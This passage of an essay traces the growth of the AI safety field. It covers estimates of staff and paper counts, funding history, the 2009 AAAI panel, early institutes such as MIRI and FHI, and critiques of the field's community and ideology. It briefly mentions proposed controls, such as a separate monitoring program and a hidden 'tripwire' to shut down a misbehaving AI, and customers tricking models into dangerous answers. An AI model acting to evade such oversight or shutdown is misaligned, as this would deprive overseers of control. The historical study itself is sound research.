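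McAleese's series also counts all of an organisation's staff from its founding, so it misses any growth from later hiring. His growth rate for staff is therefore a growth rate for organisations, weighted by size. When another reader remarked that the curve seemed to flatten in 2025, McAleese replied that the year was not over and more organisations would be founded. This was a reasonable answer, but his data could not have shown whether existing teams were hiring.

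### Who is missing and who should not be there

People at some of the listed organisations thought the total included both overcounts and undercounts. Someone at Stuart Russell's Berkeley centre said that McAleese had counted employees of AI safety organisations rather than everyone who works on AI safety. Many academics do such research without using the label or belonging to a group that does. The list gave the Berkeley centre 10 technical researchers, but this person estimated 18. It also left out many Chinese groups, including some that called themselves AI safety institutes. McAleese agreed with the main point.

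A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, by contrast, said McAleese's count of 25 people for the centre was too high. The centre works on a wide range of subjects in ethics and the humanities, the researcher said, and perhaps a quarter of its staff did anything relevant to the governance of very advanced AI. McAleese offered to lower the figure. The same doubt applies to other large entries on the non-technical list, such as the European Union's AI Office, which is listed with 50 people but enforces a law that covers much more than catastrophic risk.

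These errors partly cancel out in the total of 1,100, but not in the separate counts. The count of 600 people in technical research is probably too low, while the count of 500 in other work would be much smaller if it included only people trying to prevent an existential catastrophe.

A reader suggested that the list might be missing a third to a half of the technical staff, because each new version listed more people for past years. Much of that increase came from the new assumption about founding dates, which weakens this evidence. Still, the longer list contained more people than McAleese had expected. His 2022 curve had predicted 484 technical researchers for 2025.

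Robert Wiblin wrote in an article for the charity 80,000 Hours, probably in 2017, that fewer than 100 people worldwide were working directly on how to control advanced AI. Farquhar's figures from the same period suggest that this was right, and that the number was probably closer to 50. By 2022 the charity's *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* put the number at about 300, with a range of 100 to 1,500. Given that uncertainty, its estimate agrees with McAleese's as well as could be expected.

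The most recent estimate comes from Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, which 80,000 Hours published in February 2026. She estimates that "only a few thousand people" are focused on the most important challenges from AI. Her figure includes work on the danger that a small group will use AI to seize power and on the misuse of AI to make weapons, and she does not explain how the charity reached it, so we can't conclude that the field doubled or tripled in the five months since McAleese's count. For advanced AI risk in the narrower sense, between one and two thousand FTEs seems a reasonable guess for 2026.

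### Papers written because of the danger

Publications are another way to check the trend. A reviewer who goes by Larks covered each year's research from 2016 to the end of the decade, but he was writing to help donors choose a charity, so he did not keep a consistent count.

In *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, Riedel and Deibel (2020) tried to list everything that 17 organisations had published on the safety of transformative AI since 2016. They found about 360 papers, books and reports. They included only works written for researchers and motivated by the safety of transformative AI, and left out any that somebody would probably have written anyway.

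Their results depend heavily on such choices. The 17 organisations produced 73 technical papers in 2019 and 50 in 2020, a fall of 32%. The total fell by 11%, from 92 to 82, when papers by everyone else were included, and rose by 29%, from 125 to 161, when blog posts were included too. Riedel and Deibel could not explain the fall. They considered the pandemic, delays in reporting new papers and a move towards blogs, but the first two should also have affected research on strategy and governance, which had not fallen. They advised readers not to draw strong conclusions.

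Jacob Steinhardt, who had argued with MIRI about its strategy in 2013, objected that the database favoured people at well-known organisations. It included a paper on robust image recognition by Dan Hendrycks and others, some of them at DeepMind, but left out another Hendrycks paper from the same year that had four times as many citations and no co-author at DeepMind. Riedel replied that he would probably exclude both.

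Steinhardt also saw a problem with judging papers by their motive. Two early papers, one of them partly his own, had presented promising ways to prove things about how a neural network behaves, and many other computer scientists then took up the subject. He suspected that the database would have included the same work if a few people at MIRI had done it and been ignored. Riedel said he would rather exclude the hypothetical MIRI papers too, since he was not an expert and could not judge hundreds of papers on their merits. His approach is consistent, but it means a topic can drop out of the count because safety researchers got other researchers interested in it.

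### Papers about safety, whatever the reason

Counts made without regard to motive are much larger. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) covers all 55,794 papers that the three main machine learning conferences accepted from 2019 to mid-2026. It used a language model to classify each paper, from its title and abstract, as being about the safety of advanced AI, a related subject such as fairness, or something else.

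| Year | Papers on safety | All papers | Safety as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (two of three conferences) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The first figure is low because early safety researchers often published elsewhere. Riedel and Deibel found 73 technical papers for 2019 from the 17 organisations they studied alone. But the rise since 2023 is too large for changes in publishing habits to explain all of it.

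The most common subject was interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, with 657 papers. Agent foundations, MIRI's old programme, had 27. Five of the nine papers from 2019 were connected to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text was available. The method misses perhaps a tenth of these connections, but most of the recent growth clearly came from researchers whom the institutes neither employed nor paid.

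This could mean that concern about advanced AI has spread through the profession, or that language models have become products and their makers need to stop customers from tricking the models into giving dangerous answers. Both are probably true, and a title and abstract seldom show which one motivated the researchers. The analysis does not include ratings of the papers' relevance to extinction, because language models were bad at judging it. Riedel and Deibel would presumably have excluded many of these papers as work that somebody would have done anyway.

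The largest counts of AI safety articles come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. ETO's *How we define AI safety* explains that the subject had no accepted definition, so the centre's staff wrote one and tested it by sorting articles by hand. Their definition is deliberately broad and covers most concepts that people link with safety or security. They then trained a program to apply it. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 such articles in English from 2018 to 2023. The yearly number rose by 312% over that period but was still only about 2% of all AI research.

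ETO warns that its program makes mistakes and that all its figures are estimates, and a later revision shows how rough they are. In the first version, 30% of the articles, or about 13,500, had an American author. ETO's later page, *AI safety*, covers 2019 to 2024 and lists 11,829 American articles, or 21%, even though the worldwide total had risen to roughly 56,000. ETO had improved its information on where authors worked in the meantime, so the growth rates by country may be more reliable than the shares. American output rose by 66% between 2019 and 2024, and Chinese output by 365%, excluding articles published only in Chinese.

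The Georgetown centre had earlier used a narrower definition. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) looked only at interpretability, robustness (whether a system stays reliable in unfamiliar conditions), and ways for a system to learn what its goal should be. They did not claim that these three areas covered the whole subject.

*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes another method. The writer began with about 350 known papers, collected about 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and kept the roughly 3,000 that a language model confidently classed as AI safety. This method can find papers by people outside the field, but only if they cite work by people in it.

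### Where the measures agree

The estimates disagree about the speed of growth, partly because they cover different years and partly because their definitions differ.

| Measure | Period | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Spending, from AI Impacts | 2014–2016 | 94% |
| Spending in 2014 compared with grants in 2024 | 2014–2024 | 51% |
| Technical staff, McAleese's curve | 2010–2025 | 21% |
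| Technical staff, starting from 25 people | 2016–2025 | 44% |
| Conference papers, from *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | 2020–2025 | 96% |
| Articles on safety in the broadest sense, from ETO | 2018–2023 | 33% |

Even the lowest of these growth rates, which is too low, would double the field in less than four years. The field was tiny by any definition until at least 2016. Wiblin's upper limit of 100 people seems to be the highest figure anyone gave at the time. The only higher estimate, McAleese's, rests on an assumption he has admitted was wrong for the early years.

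Most of the growth in numbers is recent. The conference count more than tripled in 2024 alone, and over three-quarters of the technical groups on McAleese's list date from 2021 or later. But funding began to grow quickly in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's success cannot have started the growth.

It is less clear whether safety research has gained on AI research as a whole. At the three conferences, its share rose from 0.3% to 8.3%. In ETO's broader count, its share was still about 2% in 2023, after five years of rapid growth, because other AI research was growing too. The companies that build the most advanced systems have also grown faster than McAleese's list of people trying to make those systems safe. OpenAI went from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025.

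## Why the field was small and why it grew

At the end of 2012 the field had the equivalent of at most three full-time technical researchers, and in September 2025 it had about 600. People have blamed its small early size on a lack of money, AI researchers' low opinion of the subject, a shortage of problems to work on, slow progress in AI, or the founders. The organisations differed enough in their hosts, donors and staff that comparing them can test some of these explanations.

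| Organisation | Host | Main early donors | Early recruits | Main work | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2000 | None | Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn, individual supporters | LessWrong readers, young mathematicians | Mathematics of Friendly AI | Has campaigned for a halt since 2024 |
| FHI, 2005 | Oxford | James Martin, Amlin | Philosophers and scientists | Philosophy and strategy | Oxford closed it in 2024 |
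| GCRI, 2011 | None | A few small donors | Risk analysts | Comparing catastrophic risks | One person left in the core team |
| CSER, 2012 | Cambridge | Tallinn, research grants | Postdocs from many disciplines | Several catastrophic risks | 14 full-time staff in early 2025 |
| FLI, 2014 | None | Tallinn, Elon Musk | Academic volunteers | Conferences and grants | Mostly campaigns, with over 35 staff |
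| Stuart Russell's centre, 2016 | Berkeley | Open Philanthropy | Computer science students | Machines that learn what people want | 10 to 18 technical researchers in 2025 |
| DeepMind's safety team, 2016 | Google | Google | Machine learning researchers | Experiments on learning systems | About 30 researchers in 2025 |
| OpenAI's safety team, 2016 | OpenAI | OpenAI's founders, Open Philanthropy | Machine learning researchers | Learning from human feedback | Leaders left in 2020–21 and in 2024 |

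### Money

Lack of money explains GCRI's size fairly well, since its leaders wanted to work full-time and could not afford to. It also left CSER without researchers for nearly three years. But it does not explain the Singularity Institute's size. Tallinn, who gave the institute money and had no reason to play down its needs, said in May 2011 that he thought it had enough for what it was doing (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). He wanted its staff to think about how they could spend more on looking for answers. He knew of only two to five safety-conscious research groups like it, depending on how one counts.

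People outside the institutes had a harder time getting funding. Sandberg writes that academic funders prefer a topic with prestige, a track record, a clear target and an obvious home discipline, and that FHI began with none of these. Before 2015, a computer scientist at an ordinary university had almost nowhere to apply for money to work on AI risk. When FLI offered grants that year, about 300 people applied, though some probably wanted to relabel existing research.

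Governments and companies were spending heavily on AI at the time, and a small fraction of that money could have paid for safety research. The shortage of money was therefore partly a result of AI researchers' low opinion of the subject.

### What leading AI researchers thought in 2009

The best record of that opinion comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American society for AI research. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 panel members, including Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Oren Etzioni. None of them worked at the Singularity Institute or FHI. Nineteen of the members met in February 2009 at Asilomar, where FLI held a conference eight years later.

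*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) summarised the panel's discussions that August. The members were sceptical that there would be an intelligence explosion or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. They suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. They thought futurists and novelists dwelt on utopia and catastrophe and overlooked nearer problems, such as privacy, legal liability for a machine's mistakes, and computer viruses that learn about their victims.

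Horvitz and Selman chose Asilomar partly because of the biologists' 1975 meeting there, but they stressed the differences. The biologists had faced a sudden advance and had recently suspended some experiments. AI researchers, by contrast, openly called their progress "somewhat disappointing".

The panel's members agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. Some also wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion, and thought technical work could show how likely one was. The Singularity Institute was asking for much the same research, but the panel did not think it was urgent or that the risk of extinction was the reason to do it.

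It is harder to tell why the members were sceptical. Horvitz and Selman's interim report covers the scepticism in a few sentences and gives neither the arguments behind it nor the number who dissented.

The book *Singularity Hypotheses* reprinted the summary in 2012 with two replies (both in Horvitz and Selman 2012). Itamar Arel thought the panel's conclusions reflected frustration that a long-awaited breakthrough had not come. He warned that dismissing human-level AI might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions", and gave deep learning as an example of what neuroscience could inspire. Vernor Vinge's reply was milder than his earlier writing might suggest. He agreed with the panel about improving how people and computers work together, and thought nobody needed to "cry in the wilderness", because more and more people would join in anyway.

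### How the Singularity Institute responded

The institute made little effort to answer the panel. A LessWrong reader who found the summary through another website wondered how the community had missed it. In a LessWrong discussion in late 2009, Robin Hanson asked Eliezer Yudkowsky why most academic experts who had considered his main arguments did not accept his claims.

Yudkowsky replied that he knew of hardly any academics, apart from Hanson and Bostrom's circle, who had tried to consider them. He suspected that the panel had made a snap judgment, since academics gain nothing by taking a silly-sounding subject seriously. Hanson pointed out that Yudkowsky had not put his key arguments into a compact paper for a standard journal or asked the panel for its reasons. Yudkowsky said he would gladly answer Horvitz's questions, but that senior researchers probably would not pay attention even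 if he spent a huge amount of effort trying to get it.

Yudkowsky may have been right about the snap judgment, since nothing in the published summary contradicts him. But Hanson's complaint was also fair, because neither side could learn from the other if neither asked. Another participant in the discussion suggested that panel members who privately found the argument plausible might have kept quiet to protect their reputations, which could happen on any such panel.

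### Did the founders put people off?

Some people found Yudkowsky hard to take. Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead developer of general AI, as telling an audience in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". Much later, *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* acknowledged that Yudkowsky had probably spent more time thinking about AI risk than anyone else, but questioned how far readers should trust him, given his record of dramatic and confident beliefs.

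Yet FHI and GCRI also stayed small, though their styles were quite different from the Singularity Institute's. FHI belonged to a famous university and published in academic journals, and GCRI used the ordinary methods of risk analysis. If the Singularity Institute's style had been the main obstacle, FHI and GCRI should have attracted many more researchers. The institute's reputation may have hurt them, as Open Philanthropy later suspected it had hurt other safety researchers, but that would not explain why so few people had taken up the subject before the institute had a reputation.

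The founders' isolation probably mattered more to the kind of work they did. In 2011 Karnofsky told Tallinn that he saw few of the technical credentials he would expect. He suggested that if the institute had unusual insight into general AI, it should be able to develop something useful along the way, such as better speech recognition or translation. Tallinn compared this to requiring a cure for a terminal disease to have some other use. His answer makes sense for someone expecting a catastrophe, but it left outsiders with no ordinary way to judge the institute's ability.

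### Problems and working systems

Dario Amodei gave another reason for doubt in the same conversation. When Tallinn compared safety research to defusing a bomb, Amodei answered that there might be no bomb, or that it might look very different from what they imagined, and that the obvious way to defuse it might set it off. He found the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI so vague that they most likely would not apply to what actually happened. Bostrom faced the same difficulty when recruiting. He told Ough that he had wanted people who could work without "a very clear methodology or a clear paradigm", but most academics cannot build a career on such work.

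Five years later Amodei helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described problems that a student could program and test. MIRI had also published well-defined problems, but fewer people worked on them than it had hoped. Researchers needed precise problems that were also close to their own skills, and preferably a system to try them on. By 2016 they had learning programs that played computer games and sometimes found unwanted ways to score points.

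Sandberg recalls that AI researchers doubted there was any real science in AI safety, and that FHI's staff began publishing regularly at AI conferences partly to answer them. That would have been much harder in 2009, when there were few research problems to work on. Problems were scarce partly because AI had progressed slowly, and many questions about how learning systems go wrong became practical only when those systems worked reasonably well.

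Selman, the panel's co-chair, also thought progress in AI had changed opinion. In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, which share a title with his session at the Puerto Rico conference, he recalled that AI researchers in 2009 had found the warnings, which came from outside the profession, too alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds.

Selman's main explanation was that machines had begun to see and hear. Researchers had spent decades on methods for planning, searching and learning from rewards, but most of these methods had to be given a description of the surroundings. He said that a robot car of 2005 had driven around "blind". Once perception worked, programmers could apply the older methods to the real world. He added that the profession had not predicted the success of deep learning, and that many researchers had given up on neural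 networks.

Selman had helped to write the sceptical summary of 2009, so his account is good evidence that progress changed expert opinion. It is weaker evidence of how many people changed their minds, because he gave no figures. He also found no agreement about what to do next. He suggested safeguards such as mathematical proofs that limit a system's behaviour, or a separate program to monitor it. Tallinn had proposed something similar in 2011, a hidden "tripwire" that would shut down a misbehaving AI. Selman called his approach "Friendly AI by design" and credited it to Russell. "Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's term, and Selman, a leading computer scientist, evidently now found it acceptable.

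The panel also had a lasting effect inside the profession. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traced that project's origins to the panel's work.

### What had already grown

A cause has to come before its effect, and several popular explanations for the field's growth fit only part of it.

| Possible cause | When it could first act | What had already happened |
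|---|---|---|
| AlexNet and deep learning | Late 2012 | FHI had turned to AI and hired two technical researchers; GCRI had opened |
| *Superintelligence* | Summer 2014 | CSER and FLI existed; MIRI's donations and grants had risen by about 75% in 2013 |
| Musk's gift to FLI | January 2015, with the first payments in September | *Superintelligence* was a bestseller, and FLI had held its first conference |
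| Open Philanthropy's large grants | 2016 | The field's spending had nearly doubled in 2015 |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | The field had the equivalent of about 400 full-time staff |

FHI had begun to move towards AI by January 2011, too early for deep learning to explain the change. Ough connects the change with the end of an "AI winter", a period when interest and money are scarce. A general revival may have encouraged FHI's staff. AlexNet's later victory can explain why many more computer scientists were willing to listen by 2015.

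*Superintelligence* better explains the attention the field received in 2014 and 2015 and the rise in FHI's funding. But some of the people it supposedly converted were already interested. Musk had already tried to buy DeepMind, and Karnofsky was swayed less by the book than by the lack of a convincing rebuttal.

Ough calls Musk's donation the first major funding for AI safety, and adds that his enthusiasm later endangered FHI's reputation. It was certainly the first large sum for researchers outside the institutes. According to figures published by AI Impacts, spending in the field rose by about $1.5 million in 2015, none of it for technical research at universities. In 2016 it rose by a further $3.3 million, and universities accounted for $1.2 million of that, more than a third. FLI's grant winners had spent little before 2016, and Russell's centre had only just opened. New donors therefore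 explain a good deal of the growth in 2016 but little of the earlier growth.

The rationalist community and effective altruism supplied people before they supplied large sums of money. *Building the field of AI safety* estimates that a few dozen people worked full-time on the subject in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025, and attributes much of the increase to deliberate recruiting and training. The post also encourages readers to do this work, so it may overstate the work's value. Training courses attract people who already want to enter the field, so measuring a course's effect would require comparing the people it accepted with similar applicants it turned away.

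The evidence for the two movements' influence is better for the early years, when many of the Singularity Institute's visiting fellows found the institute through LessWrong and hardly anyone else was recruiting for the subject. By 2026, most safety papers at the main conferences had no detectable connection to the field's organisations or funders. The movements can therefore explain the field's origins much better than its recent size.

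### A community that produces its own knowledge

Shazeda Ahmed and several colleagues at Princeton University put much more weight on community and donors. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, they argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (roughly, the view that protecting the distant future is a moral priority) have merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied four of its activities: web forums and careers advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

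According to Ahmed and her colleagues, recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They imagine a computer science student who joins a discussion group, reads *Superintelligence*, and finds forums that debate the future of AI. The student then takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. The community influences the student's choice of career and supplies most of the evidence the student uses to judge that choice. They add that members who work in companies, universities and policy organisations carry the community's ideas to people who have never visited the forums.

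Some accounts also stress the role of money. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed a large sum to effective altruist and longtermist causes through the Future Fund, which paid for many of the community's organisations, media and research projects. The fund closed when his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt that year.

Plenty of evidence fits this account, though it describes the years after 2015 better than the first decade. Open Philanthropy could support the same person from a first degree to a first job, and Karnofsky lived with two of the advisers who helped him judge the field. In the first decade, Yudkowsky and Bostrom had followers but no donor as large as Open Philanthropy. Tallinn began giving because the argument worried him, and Karnofsky's staff made large grants only after he had changed his mind. The donors largely decided how many people could be paid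 to act on the concern, but they did not create it.

The collapse of FTX was a rough test of how much the field depended on one donor. Ahmed and her colleagues observe that the community was still thriving afterwards, and later counts of staff and papers rose. This suggests that the field could survive losing a rich donor, although Open Philanthropy still supported it.

Their findings do not show whether the community's beliefs are true, since climate scientists also share methods, meetings and funders. A close community deserves suspicion if it filters out criticism, so outsiders' opinions are a useful check. The AAAI panel disagreed with the institutes in 2009. But in the 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, most of whom had no connection with the community, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. That is much lower than Tallinn's double-digit estimate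 in 2011, but too high to dismiss the concern as limited to one group.

The community's own response sometimes had little substance. When someone posted the paper's abstract and introduction on LessWrong, one reader found the text hard to follow and could not identify its main point, and another discussed the formatting. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* took a related criticism more seriously, arguing that people worried about existential risk had escaped academia's baggage but perhaps lost some of its strengths by building their own intellectual ecosystem. It also pointed out that OpenAI made the breakthrough behind GPT in 2018, although a university could in theory have made it. AI research in general was moving out of universities, so the safety field's distance from them was not entirely its own choice.

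### The argument about ideology

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to co-lead Google's research on AI ethics, and Émile Torres, who found Bostrom's old email, make a harsher argument. They treat transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism as a single bundle of ideologies, which they call TESCREAL and trace to the eugenics movement of the early twentieth century. One link they cite is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" and was president of the British Eugenics Society.

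Gebru and Torres argue that people who promise a paradise built by general AI and people who warn that it will kill everyone share the same basic beliefs, and that both groups help make the technology seem inevitable. They would prefer that companies build systems with limited, well-defined purposes, which engineers can test properly.

The institutes and the companies were linked. Thiel and Tallinn put money into both the Singularity Institute and DeepMind, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky belonged to the Extropians mailing list. These connections support the charge that some people who feared advanced AI also helped to build it.

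The argument about eugenics is weaker, because people can inherit a word or an interest in technology without inheriting the politics once attached to it. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who defend a left-wing form of transhumanism, objected in 2023 that the label groups together people with conflicting aims. People given the label disagree about whether anyone should build general AI, and MIRI now wants governments to stop its development.

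The worry is also older than most of these movements. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, on the "catastrophe" of machines coming to dominate people. It traces the fear to how people have imagined intelligent machines since Wiener's time. Transhumanism may explain why a few people were willing to spend their careers on the danger in 2000, but not why hundreds of computer scientists with no known connection to the institutes were publishing on AI safety by 2026.
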